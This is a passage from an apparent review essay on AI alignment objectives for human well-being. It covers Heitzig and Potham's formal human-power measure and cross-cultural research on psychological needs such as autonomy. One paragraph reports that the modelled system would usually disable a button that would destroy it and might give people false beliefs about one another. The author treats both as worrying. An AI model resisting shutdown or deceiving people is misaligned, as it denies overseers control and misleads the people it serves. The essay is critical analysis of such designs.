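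Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several replies to the worry that people won't agree. Developers could use norms that people would agree to if they bargained, without holding a negotiation every time. Where a system has little effect on anyone except its user, people can each have their own and don't need to agree. And it should be much easier to agree on some norms than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

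The last of these replies is persuasive, but the other two don't help much with AI companions. If the people concerned haven't bargained, the developer or the model will usually have to guess what they would have agreed to. And whether a lonely user talks until morning is mostly the user's own affair, so negotiated norms would offer little guidance and the system would go back to following the user's wishes.

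### Aspirations in place of agreement

Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that even a fair process of agreement can produce bad norms. In *Position*, they object to the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues because people who hold harmful values could bring them into the negotiation and get the group to endorse them. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent "discipline" in a given month and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary.

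They would instead hold AI to standards that people aspire to but don't always meet. The system's objective is competence, but it must also meet minimum requirements for accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which it can't trade for a better result. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial, and it may not exaggerate the benefits of a treatment even if that would make the patient more likely to take it. The rule against exaggerating matters for anyone who wants AI to promote well-being, because a system trained only to produce good outcomes would probably learn that comforting lies sometimes work.

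One objection is that these standards are themselves a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of them comes from within some tradition, but reply that each standard has an outside check that doesn't depend on what a population prefers. Developers can compare a model's claims with the facts, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. They can also check whether the model helps people get around rules that are supposed to apply to everyone.

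The standards still leave out a good deal, including much of what Kazeev and Phan's own example requires. As they note, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model there could accurately tell a parent about the harms, stay within the law, and still give advice on how to hit a child. To refuse, it would need a standard like Nussbaum's bodily integrity.

Competence doesn't settle the matter either, since someone has to decide which outcome counts. Kazeev and Phan defer to the user's goal and treat disagreement over contested goals as legitimate. For the lonely user, that means going back to preferences. Kazeev and Phan mention autonomy, competence and relatedness as things people aspire to in their own lives, but don't make them part of the standard.

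In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023), a psychology researcher and executive coach, objects to any attempt to write down what AI should value. Perry argues that what people want depends on their surroundings, and that anyone who thinks they fully understand their own values will be surprised by how they behave somewhere new. On this view, any list would leave something out, and a powerful system might sacrifice whatever was missing.

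Perry would rather build AI that helps people notice more of their options. In one example, a young man comes home miserable after a girl didn't laugh at his jokes, and a diary chatbot asks when else he has felt this way and what those occasions had in common. It gives no advice and needs no account of what he ought to want. Perry hasn't tested the idea, but it suggests that a system could be useful to people even if it has no information about their goals.

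### A measure of power over any goal

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) express a similar idea mathematically. They share Sen's interest in capability, but they think that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile and that using one would require an AI system to understand what each item means. They also avoid inferring people's actual goals, since goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. Their system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal. It uses this model to calculate how able people are to get whatever they might want.

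The calculation begins with one person and one goal, which can be any condition of the world, such as being at her sister's house. Her **goal-attainment capability**, *C*, is 1 if the condition already holds and 0 if she has no chance of reaching it. In other cases, it is the value that *C* will have on average after the next step, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1:

*C*(now) = *γ* × expected *C*(after the next step)

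*C* is therefore the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, reduced for every step it takes. If the visit takes two steps and succeeds half the time, and *γ* is 0.99, then *C* is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.49. The calculation uses a model of how she would really behave, including her mistakes, so an invitation she would never notice doesn't increase *C*.

Her **individual power**, *I*, combines her capabilities for all possible goals:

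*I* = log₂(*C*₁^*ζ* + *C*₂^*ζ* + …)

The exponent *ζ* must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, so the formula adds up squares. The unit is the bit, and she gains one each time the number of goals she can reach for certain doubles.

| What she can attain | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each for certain | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Four goals, each with probability ½ | ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
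| One goal, for certain | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Four goals with even chances of success count the same as one certain goal, because squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Heitzig and Potham intend this because they think a person has more power when she can rely on getting what she chooses. The examples ignore the discount. They also ignore the full model's assumption that the present state of the world always satisfies at least one possible goal. This assumption prevents *I* from falling below zero.

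The main argument for squaring also leaves out that assumption. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Someone who can bring about any of them has 2 bits of power. If one outcome will happen whatever she does, neither she nor chance has any power, so she has 0 bits. If a fair lottery picks the outcome, chance has all the power, and by symmetry she should have −2 bits. Squaring gives this result, because 4 × (¼)² is ¼, and log₂ ¼ is −2.

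The **total across people**, *P*, favours those with the least power:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

The parameter *ξ* can be any number above 0, and larger values protect the least powerful more strongly. Setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Power of two people | Sum inside the brackets | Total, *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | about −0.09 |

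Both pairs have 4 bits between them, but the unequal pair has a much lower total. As long as anyone has 0 bits, *P* can't rise above zero, however powerful everyone else becomes. Heitzig and Potham also prove that if *ξ* is 1, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. If *ξ* is 3, no gain to seven such people can. They accept that this may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea that every individual has some minimal rights.

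Further formulas extend the total over time and over uncertain futures. The AI system then tends to choose actions that should lead to more long-term power, but it does not always choose the one with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and a system that maximised the measure could damage those aspects.

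### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in a series of small models, and many of the consequences are attractive. The system wouldn't overwhelm people with options. In one model, where a person offered six options picks the one she wants about 60 per cent of the time, six is close to the ideal number, because with more she would make too many mistakes. The system would also check before obeying an instruction that might be an error. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and *γ* is 0.99, it would ask for confirmation once and then act.

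Other consequences are worrying. The system would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so too often or they relied on it too much, but it would usually disable a button that would destroy it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase people's total power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply is hard to accept in a proposal for safe AI, since it relies on the measure being right in the cases where people would want to overrule it. However, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for misleading people about how others will behave.

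They also suggest that developers could make the system assume a small chance, at any moment, that it will stop working. With a companion chatbot, a user who had no other company would then count as having less power than one who also had friends, so helping that user make friends would serve the system's goal.

All of this is theory so far. An earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gave the "cautious assessment" that such a measure might be a safer objective than utility. They have since called for independent critics to attack the whole approach, and they plan to develop methods for testing it with real people.

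### When every goal counts the same

The obvious objection is that the measure treats trivial and vital goals alike. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires this by making individual power depend only on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably.

Suppose a woman can count on eating properly, sleeping, getting out of the house and seeing a friend. She can reach four goals, so she has 2 bits of power. She then gets an AI system that runs her home. She loses touch with the friend, but she can now choose among thirteen colours of bedroom light. If each colour is a separate goal, she can reach sixteen goals and has 4 bits, so by this measure the system has doubled her power.

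The measure takes some indirect account of importance. Someone who is dead, ill or exhausted can reach few goals of any kind, so a system that promotes long-term power has a reason to protect health and sleep. Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person most probably won't use them that way. Money, literacy and freedom of movement should also score highly, because they are useful for so many purposes. The measure is weakest on things that matter enormously but aren't a means to much else, such as being able to sit with a dying parent.

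Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, instead of choosing a separate set. This would prevent anyone from padding the set with light colours, but someone would still have to decide how finely the model divides up the world. If the model recorded the colour of the light but not whether a friend was in the room, the result would be distorted in the same way.

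They also consider weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the system learns. This would be a compromise between a system that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant that tries to find out what they want. Few people care much about a particular shade of light, so the woman's goal of seeing her friend would count for more. But if she had given up hope of that, the system might learn to give the goal less weight just when she most needed help. A developer could avoid this by setting the weights in advance according to how much each goal matters, but the result would be a fixed list of weighted needs.

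Heitzig and Potham's measure may work better as a limit on what a system does than as its objective. They describe a system that helps its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that it predicts will keep people's long-term power at or above the present level. Most of the time it would follow the user's preferences, and it wouldn't need to identify which goals mattered most. The light colours could still offset the loss of the friend unless the developer named a few goals whose loss nothing could offset.

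## Do people in every culture have the same needs?

If a developer chose a few goals for an AI system and held that nothing could make up for losing any of them, those goals would have to suit everyone who uses it. Suppose a seventeen-year-old, who could be in Accra, Chengdu or Ohio, tells a chatbot that her father wants her to study pharmacy and asks what she should do. A model meant to support autonomy could urge her to decide for herself or help her work out whether she agrees with her father. If only people raised to value independence need autonomy, both replies may do her little good, and the first could cause trouble at home.

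Most of the evidence is about autonomy, which psychologists have tested across cultures far more thoroughly than most other needs on the lists. In much of the debate, though, people are arguing about different claims, because calling a need universal can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of "universal"

| Claim | What it means for autonomy | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants it | People everywhere wish to act willingly | None of the needs theories |
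| Everyone benefits from it | People everywhere do better with it and worse without it | Self-determination theory, Max-Neef, Doyal and Gough |
| Everyone benefits equally | It makes as much difference in Seoul as in Chicago | A strict version of self-determination theory |
| Everyone would endorse it as a goal | People everywhere could accept it as something a society should secure | Nussbaum |

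People can share a need without wanting what they need or benefiting equally from getting it. Sailors needed vitamin C for centuries before anyone knew to want it. A sailor with scurvy gains more from an orange than a fruit seller does, although both need vitamin C.

Self-determination theorists hold that everyone benefits from autonomy, including people who don't care about it. *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)‑Being for K‑12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) describes a strict version in which the benefit is equally large in every culture, but the theory could still be true if the size varied. Doyal and Gough argue that anyone who lacks health or autonomy suffers serious harm, which is compatible with some people gaining much more than others from having more of either. Nussbaum hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept her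 list as a basis for politics, so her view depends more on what people would endorse. Sen proposes no list, so he doesn't need any of the four claims.

The claim that everyone wants what is on the list is the one an AI developer needs least. If it were true, following people's wishes would usually be enough. Setting a floor requires that nearly everyone is harmed by falling below it. A developer who wanted to maximise a score would also have to know that people benefit equally, or how much the benefit varies. Whether people endorse the list affects whether a company is entitled to apply it to those who never chose it. Even if the list is right about what the seventeen-year-old needs, her whole town could object to a foreign company promoting it.

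### Six needs in 123 countries

The broadest test is Louis Tay and Ed Diener's *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), which used Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. It covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery, and autonomy. In every region, people whose needs were met tended to report higher well-being.

Different needs were associated with different kinds of well-being. How people rated their lives as a whole depended most on food and shelter. Positive feelings were associated mainly with social support and respect, and negative feelings with a lack of basic necessities, respect or autonomy. A developer who judged a chatbot by how cheerful its users were might therefore learn a lot about their social support but very little about whether they had adequate housing.

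Each need also mattered largely independently of the others. People who were short of food still tended to feel better if they had friends and respect, which counts against any plan to meet physical needs before social ones. People rated their lives more highly when others in their country had their needs met, whatever their own situation.

The poll is good evidence that people in very different places benefit from roughly the same things, but the evidence is shallow because the poll asked only a few short questions about each need, all at one time.

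### Autonomy in East Asia and North America

The dispute about autonomy has mostly been about East Asia, where critics expect it to matter less. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2018) pooled 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia, with 12,906 participants. The correlation between autonomy and well-being was 0.46, which is strong for this kind of research. The correlations for the two regions differed by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Fourteen East Asian samples can't rule out a modest difference, but the results make it unlikely that autonomy matters in the United States and not in East Asia.

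Most of those participants were adults. Vite and colleagues pooled 90 reports on schoolchildren from any country and did find differences. The table gives the average correlations between how well children's need for autonomy was met and how they were doing.

| Region | With well-being | With ill-being (such as depression or burnout) |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 0.45 | −0.26 |
| Southern Europe | 0.44 | −0.20 |
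| Western Europe | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Middle East | 0.37 | Too few studies |
| Northern Europe | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| United States and Canada | 0.27 | −0.40 |

The results in the well-being column contradict the critics' prediction. Autonomy was more closely associated with well-being in East Asia than in North America, and in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. Vite and colleagues suggest that people respond most to what they seldom get, as hungry people do to food. If East Asian families and schools support autonomy less consistently, a child who does feel autonomous may gain more from it.

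The ill-being column doesn't fit that explanation well, since the link there is strongest in North America. But the North American figure comes from only seven studies, and a country's level of individualism did not predict the strength of this link. Vite and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results were missing, which would make all the averages too high.

It looks doubtful from these figures that everyone benefits equally, although Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with that claim. The weaker claim that everyone benefits holds up in every region with enough studies to check it. Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America had too few.

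### Parents and children in 53 countries

Parenting is a harder test, because families differ widely in how much they expect children to obey. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) pooled 238 studies with 126,423 participants to compare parents' support for autonomy with psychological control, in which parents use guilt and threats or withhold affection.

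Autonomy support correlated with children's well-being at 0.30, and psychological control correlated with ill-being at 0.26. Neither correlation differed significantly between regions, or with how individualistic or hierarchical a country was. However, the 0.30 figure comes from only 46 of the 238 studies, because most of the research was about control and ill-being.

The largest study of this question is Pinquart and Nguyen's *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support* (2026), which covers 404 studies of 266,627 young people in 53 countries. Parental autonomy support had a correlation of −0.18 with anxiety, depression and similar problems, and −0.13 with aggression and delinquency.

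Pinquart and Nguyen also worked out where the variation in results came from. For anxiety and depression, about 70 per cent of it was between studies done in the same country, only 8 per cent was between countries, and none was between the ten regions of the world. Two studies of Chinese teenagers could easily differ as much as a Chinese study and a Belgian one. When Pinquart and Nguyen analysed each country separately, they found a significant link with anxiety and depression in 18 of the 23 countries that had enough data, but a significant link with aggression and delinquency in only 8 of 19.

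They then separated parents' encouragement of acting willingly, which is autonomy in the theory's sense, from their encouragement of independence.

| What parents encourage | Correlation with anxiety and depression | Correlation with aggression and delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Acting willingly | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Independence | −0.13 | −0.07 |

A correlation of −0.22 is modest. Among young people with more anxiety and depression than average, about 59 per cent would have parents who were less supportive than average.

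Parents' encouragement of independence had a weaker link with lower anxiety and depression in countries where people accept large inequalities of power, including between parents and children. Pinquart and Nguyen suggest that children in these countries may take such encouragement as a lack of interest in them. The link for encouraging children to act willingly did not change with culture. This difference between the two is somewhat uncertain, because Pinquart and Nguyen could classify only about 60 per cent of the studies, and parents who encourage one usually encourage the other.

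The research supports helping the seventeen-year-old find out whether she agrees with her father. If she does, she can study pharmacy willingly, and a chatbot that pressed her to choose something else would undermine her autonomy. This advice seems reasonable in both Accra and Ohio, but it is inferred from what parents do, and a chatbot plays a much smaller part in her life than a parent does.

### What the questionnaires can compare

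All these studies assume that people in different countries understand the questions the same way. Psychologists test this assumption by checking for measurement invariance, and *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels. Configural invariance means that the same statements belong together in each country. Metric invariance means that a given rise in the underlying feeling changes people's answers by the same amount in each country, so researchers can compare how closely autonomy goes with happiness in Peru and in Poland. Scalar invariance means that people with the same underlying feeling give the same answers wherever they live. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare countries' averages, as *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* explains.

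If people in one country think it boastful to agree strongly that they are capable, their average competence score will be low however capable they feel, and ranking countries by that score would be misleading. But those who feel more capable will probably still score higher than others in the same country, so competence scores can still correlate with well-being within that country.

Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, tested the BPNSFS, the standard questionnaire for the three psychological needs, on 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. They found "partial-to-strong" invariance. "Strong" means scalar, and "partial" means that some statements work the same way in every group and others don't. When invariance is partial, researchers can let the inconsistent statements differ between groups and base their comparisons on the consistent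 ones, provided there are enough of them.

Partial invariance can therefore support comparisons of correlations, and of averages if researchers adjust them carefully. It doesn't justify ranking countries by raw scores. Nor does it justify using one cut-off score in every language to decide whose needs are frustrated, as a developer might do after translating the questionnaire.

Howard and Slemp (2026), in *Why we need a living meta-analysis of self-determination theory*, compared students' average reports of autonomy support in education across 21 countries. China's average was among the higher ones, but Chinese students also gave the highest average reports of having their autonomy thwarted. China may well have many supportive teachers and many controlling ones. Or Chinese students may agree more readily with any statement, which would raise both averages. The averages can't show which explanation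 is right because, as Howard and Slemp note, nobody has established invariance for all the scales they used.

Invariance is also not evidence that a need is good for anyone. A questionnaire about belief in horoscopes could work the same way in 32 countries without the belief being good for people. And Grubbs and colleagues' participants may not be typical of their countries, because they volunteered for the International Sex Survey.

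### The critics' case

The best-known objection comes from the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the pair argued in 1991 that people in collectivist cultures don't need autonomy, because they put duty and deference to authority first. Some experiments seem to support this. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that choosing for themselves improved white American participants' motivation and performance more than it did Asian American participants'. In a study that Pinquart and Nguyen discuss, American adolescents, but not Ghanaian ones, did better when their parents let them make independent choices.

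Self-determination theorists reply that these studies are about independence, which they don't count as autonomy. Pinquart and Nguyen's results support this, since acting willingly was the part that did not vary with hierarchy.

Pinquart and Nguyen's results are less convincing on individualism. They measured it with national scores derived from a survey of employees, not by asking the families in the 404 studies what they valued. Values also differ more within countries than between them, according to a study they cite. In the quarter of studies from the least individualistic countries, nearly 85 per cent of the results concerned acting willingly. They acknowledge that researchers may have studied independence too rarely there to tell whether it matters less.

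Another complaint is that the research comes mainly from rich countries. Bradshaw and colleagues drew 49 per cent of their studies from North America and 24 per cent from Western Europe, and had too few from Africa, Oceania or South America to test any of their correlations there. Pinquart and Nguyen found 125 studies from the United States and none from more than 140 countries. In this literature, findings said to hold "across cultures" often show only that North Americans and Europeans resemble people in a few parts of East Asia.

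Self-reports are a more serious problem. If people's moods affect their answers in every culture, researchers who relied on a single questionnaire would find a link between autonomy and well-being everywhere, even if autonomy benefited no one.

This seems to account for a good part of the correlation. In about 78 per cent of Pinquart and Nguyen's studies, all the data came from one source, usually the child. Correlations with anxiety and depression were about 0.11 stronger in studies where the same person reported on both the parenting and the problems. If the average is −0.18, the correlation between different people's reports would be only about −0.10. Bradshaw and colleagues found no significant link between psychological control and ill-being when teachers or trained observers described the parenting, though outsiders see only a small part of family life.

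Better study designs are rare. About 76 per cent of Bradshaw and colleagues' studies measured everything at a single point in time, and fewer than 4 per cent of the samples in Howard and Slemp's collection came from experiments or interventions. Pinquart and Nguyen cite two training programmes for parents that increased autonomy support, improved well-being and reduced children's problems, but both programmes took place in North America, where few people doubt that children benefit from autonomy.

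Critics also point out that supporters of the theory have done much of the testing. Richard Ryan, who helped to found it, is one of Bradshaw's co-authors. The team presented early results at the theory's conference and asked the researchers there for more data. This worry is reasonable but probably the least important of the critics' complaints. Bradshaw and colleagues published their data and code, and only three more studies came from the conference. Pinquart and Nguyen drew equally on a rival theory that treats autonomy as separation from one's parents and reached a similar conclusion. Tay and Diener were testing needs in general rather than this theory in particular.

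### Universality without uniformity

Self-determination theorists call their position "universality without uniformity". *Variations in Need Supports in Education* (2025), by Bart Soenens, Maarten Vansteenkiste and others, uses the phrase for the view that the three needs matter to students everywhere, while what supports or blocks them varies between classrooms, schools and cultures. For example, a teacher's open invitation to disagree might support autonomy in one school and embarrass the pupils in another. This view is close to Max-Neef's distinction between needs and satisfiers.

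The theory risks becoming impossible to disprove if any failure can be blamed on the satisfier, meaning the particular way of meeting a need, rather than on the claim that the need is universal. If offering choices helps American children but not Ghanaian ones, a defender can always say that choice was the wrong kind of support for Ghana.

But the defence only protects claims about what supports autonomy. The theory also predicts that people who feel pressured do worse than people who act willingly, and a defender can't explain away a failure of that prediction by saying the teachers were the wrong kind. The distinction between acting willingly and being independent was also published years before Pinquart and Nguyen used it, and they could have found that both varied with hierarchy, or that neither did. The theory is therefore testable, as long as researchers say beforehand what they expect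 to support autonomy in a given place.

Researchers could test whether everyone needs autonomy by following several thousand people for five years in a society where adults normally defer to their elders. They would check that local people understood the questionnaire as intended, and ask relatives and doctors how the participants were doing. If people who felt pressured did as well as those who acted willingly, autonomy would not be a need for everyone. An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could ask local teachers or parents to design ways to support children's autonomy, confirm that these made the children feel more autonomous, and then see whether the children were any better off.

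One study that doesn't find the expected link isn't enough to show that people in a culture lack a need. Vite and colleagues mention a study in which Chinese children's competence and relatedness were associated with fewer depressive symptoms, while their autonomy had no significant link. Across 13 studies from East Asia, however, autonomy had a clear average link with ill-being. The null result would be stronger evidence if several well-run studies of the same population found it too.

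Different evidence would refute the other claims. The regional differences that Vite and colleagues found already count against the claim of equal benefit, and larger differences in more rigorous studies would disprove it. A list of needs would fail the test of endorsement if well-informed people who were free to speak rejected part of it.

### Max-Neef's nine needs and Nussbaum's ten capabilities

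Nobody has tested Max-Neef's whole list in a similar way. Researchers have used his workshops in several countries, and participants usually name recognisable satisfiers for all nine needs. But the participants start from the list, and they would probably find something to write under almost any plausible heading. The workshops show that people in Nepal and Colombia can make sense of the list, but they can't show that people who lack idleness or creation come to harm.

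Tay and Diener's findings indirectly support some of Max-Neef's nine needs, because their questions covered something close to subsistence, protection, affection and freedom. The findings offer almost no support for idleness, creation and identity. Developers therefore have good reason to treat some of the nine as minimum requirements and others as prompts to consider what a product might be crowding out.

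Doyal and Gough have stronger evidence on physical health, because medicine has long established that people everywhere need food, clean water and protection from disease. The psychologists' studies of willingness test only part of Doyal and Gough's broader idea of autonomy, which also includes opportunities to take part in social life.

Nussbaum's list raises different problems, because a capability is an opportunity and she defends the list mainly by moral argument. Critics usually object that it reflects liberal values, since it includes sexual choice, equal property rights and critical thinking about how to live, which many traditional communities restrict on purpose. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin complained that parts of the list owed more to the outlook of an educated Western woman than to the poor women whose lives Nussbaum described.

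Nussbaum replies in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that conversations with people in India changed her list. They led her to put more emphasis on bodily integrity, property rights and dignity, which are among the items Western critics most often call Western. This is a fair point against the critics, who sometimes assume they know what women in poor countries want. It is weaker as evidence that needs are universal, since she chose whom to talk to and how to use their answers.

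Studies that ask people first and compare the answers with the list afterwards are more informative. The economist David Clark interviewed residents of a rural village and an urban township in South Africa about what makes a good life. He concluded that their views were broadly compatible with the ideas of Nussbaum and Sen, but that the two theorists said too little about the practical side of survival. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in *Disadvantage* (2007), used Nussbaum's list as the starting point for interviews in Israel and England, and found wide support for most of it. Both studies are small, and people who agree that health and affiliation matter may still disagree about how much of either a daughter should have.

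People soon disagree when the questions are specific. Adults who think children need physical punishment, for instance, would presumably reject bodily integrity for children if it ruled out smacking. Nussbaum could answer that they are mistaken, and she may well be right, but then she can't justify the list by saying that everyone endorses it. She could also say that some people accept their situation because of an adaptive preference, which is often true. But if she said this of everybody who disagreed, no survey could count as evidence against her list.

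Current evidence better supports the claim that people everywhere benefit from most of these things than the claim that everyone would endorse them as goals. That is a reason for developers to use the list to protect people from harm, but to be much more careful about promoting it. The chatbot could tell the seventeen-year-old where to get help if her father hit her, wherever she lived. It would have less reason to bring up women's property rights if she had asked about pharmacy.

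### What varies between countries

Even if people everywhere share the same needs, countries may differ greatly in how well those needs are met and in who goes without. The Global Flourishing Study is the best recent source on these differences. Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported its first results, from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries on all six inhabited continents. Their samples are nationally representative, and they plan to survey the same people every year for five years, which should eventually help to distinguish the causes of flourishing from passing moods.

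The index combines people's ratings of their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, close relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest, although Japan is far richer. Wealthy countries generally scored well on financial security and on how people rated their lives, but several scored less well on meaning and relationships. Some of these differences may reflect how people use rating scales, since a modest person in Osaka might choose a six where someone in Jakarta would choose an eight.

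Comparisons within a country avoid most of that problem, but their results also differ from country to country. Average flourishing across all 22 countries stayed fairly flat from age 18 to about 50 and then rose. It fell with age in Poland and Tanzania, and it was lowest in middle age in Japan and Kenya.

These findings are not evidence against universal needs, because the study measured how well people were doing, not whether the same things help them everywhere. They are a reason not to build AI systems that assume the same groups are likely to be struggling in every country. If a companion app looked for signs of trouble mainly among young people because they struggle most in its home market, it would focus on the wrong age group in Poland.

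The study's index also includes meaning and good character. Self-determination theorists don't count either as a basic need, yet many people would put both near the top of their own lists.

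## Do the lists cover what people value?

Suppose a woman sits with a dying neighbour twice a week, goes to Mass on Sundays and gives money to protect a wetland she will never visit. An AI system that scored her life on autonomy, competence and relatedness would count the visits as company. It would count Mass if she went willingly or talked to people afterwards, and it would hardly count the donation. If the system also planned her week and her budget, it might gradually cut the things she cares about most.

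A longer list might prevent some of this, but any list of her needs, however long, could leave out the wetland because it isn't good for her in any obvious way.

### Five lists side by side

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's research on values, which comes from outside needs theory, provides a check on the lists. He asked people in many countries to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives, and in 1992 he proposed ten basic values that people in very different cultures recognise. His list covers what people think is important, which may not be what is good for them.

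The table approximately matches his values with the four lists of needs and capabilities. The number in brackets is how many of the five lists include that item.

| Item | Three psychological needs | Max-Neef | Doyal and Gough | Nussbaum | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting by one's own choice (5) | Autonomy | Freedom | Autonomy | Practical reason | Self-direction |
| Close relationships (5) | Relatedness | Affection | Significant primary relationships | Affiliation, emotions | Benevolence |
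| Skill or understanding (5) | Competence | Understanding | Appropriate education | Senses, imagination and thought | Achievement |
| Bodily health (4) | – | Subsistence | Physical health | Life, bodily health | Security, in part |
| Safety (4) | – | Protection | Physical and economic security | Bodily integrity | Security |
| Play, rest or pleasure (3) | – | Idleness | – | Play | Hedonism |
| Creative work (3) | – | Creation | – | Senses, imagination and thought | Self-direction |
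| Public life (3) | – | Participation | Critical autonomy | Control over one's environment | – |
| Fair treatment (2) | – | – | – | Affiliation | Universalism |
| Nature and animals (2) | – | – | – | Other species | Universalism |
| Religion and custom (2) | – | – | – | Freedom of worship | Tradition |
| Identity (1) | – | Identity | – | – | – |
| Novelty and excitement (1) | – | – | – | – | Stimulation |
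| Status and power (1) | – | – | – | – | Power |
| Obedience and self-restraint (1) | – | – | – | – | Conformity |

The items that appear on all five lists are close to the three needs of self-determination theory, which is a point in that theory's favour. But the theory also has the most gaps, and the most serious is bodily safety. It omits safety on purpose, but other psychologists tend to omit it too. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* (Martela, 2024) compares ten influential accounts of subjective well-being, and only one has entries for physical needs and safety. A developer who borrowed a standard well-being questionnaire would probably have to add questions about whether users had enough to eat or were afraid of someone at home.

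Something can be on Schwartz's list without being a need. Self-determination theorists, for example, reject the desire for power as a need, and an AI system couldn't give every user more power over other people.

Benevolence is harder to match to a need in self-determination theory. Schwartz defines it as looking after the people one is close to, while relatedness is largely about feeling close to them and mattering to them. The theory therefore mainly covers being cared for, rather than caring for others, even though benevolence may be the world's most popular value. In most of the countries that Schwartz and his colleagues have compared, people rate it as the most important of the ten values and power as one of the least important.

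Doyal and Gough's list has no separate entry for play, presumably because adults can stay healthy and make informed choices without much of it. A scheduling assistant that followed the list closely could fill someone's free evenings with useful courses and leave no time for play.

The lists cover religion less well. Nussbaum's list includes the freedom to worship, and Max-Neef left transcendence off his. Schwartz's value of tradition covers respect for religious customs, but he dropped a separate value for spirituality because it didn't mean the same thing in different cultures. None of these entries describes the reason the woman would probably give for going to Mass.

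None of the five lists includes truth. Understanding and education come close, but people can feel well informed and still be wrong. The omission is odd in a target for AI systems, since truthfulness was the most common request in the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed.

In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) list five values for AI: truth, survival, sustainable existence across generations, society and education. They defend each by asking what would happen if people valued its opposite. They argue that a species that sought extinction, isolation or falsehood would die out, leaving nobody to value anything. This argument works better for survival than for truth, because Hou and Green accept that beliefs need only be "true enough" to keep the species going, and many comforting falsehoods would meet that standard.

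### Goods that benefit someone else

Martela defines well-being as a life that is good for the person living it. A life can also be good for a nation, for science or from a moral point of view, but theories of need aren't meant to describe those kinds of goodness.

By this standard, some of the gaps in the table aren't mistakes. If people need play, a list of needs should include it. But justice for strangers, kindness to animals and a habitable planet in 2200 mostly benefit someone other than the user, so a theory of what the user needs has no reason to include them. A developer who wants an AI system to respect them has to specify them separately.

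Treating them as the user's own needs could even do harm. Vansteenkiste and colleagues review a proposal by Prentice and colleagues to make morality a fourth psychological need, defined as the subjective sense that one is moral. A system that served this need could keep telling the woman she was a good person, which would be easier than protecting the wetland and might leave her just as satisfied.

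Future people are easier to include than the wetland, because they will have much the same needs as people alive now. A developer can keep the same list and count more people. Hou and Green do something similar by applying their values to groups, so that no particular person has to have children but humanity has to continue. Animals have needs as well, but lists of human needs don't describe them. Nussbaum's list has an entry for other species, but it covers only a person's opportunity to live with concern for animals and nature. Justice is mainly about how to divide things among people who all need them, so a longer list of needs wouldn't cover it.

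Helping others could belong in either group. The neighbour benefits from the visits, but the woman may benefit too, and psychologists can test whether she does.

### How psychologists test a fourth need

Vansteenkiste and colleagues say the list of three needs has always been open to additions. A candidate has to meet the theory's nine criteria, but much of the argument depends on two statistical tests. Researchers first check whether satisfying the candidate need predicts well-being after accounting for satisfaction of the existing three. They then check whether frustrating it predicts ill-being, such as depression, after accounting for frustration of the three. A basic need has to pass both tests because people are expected to suffer without it.

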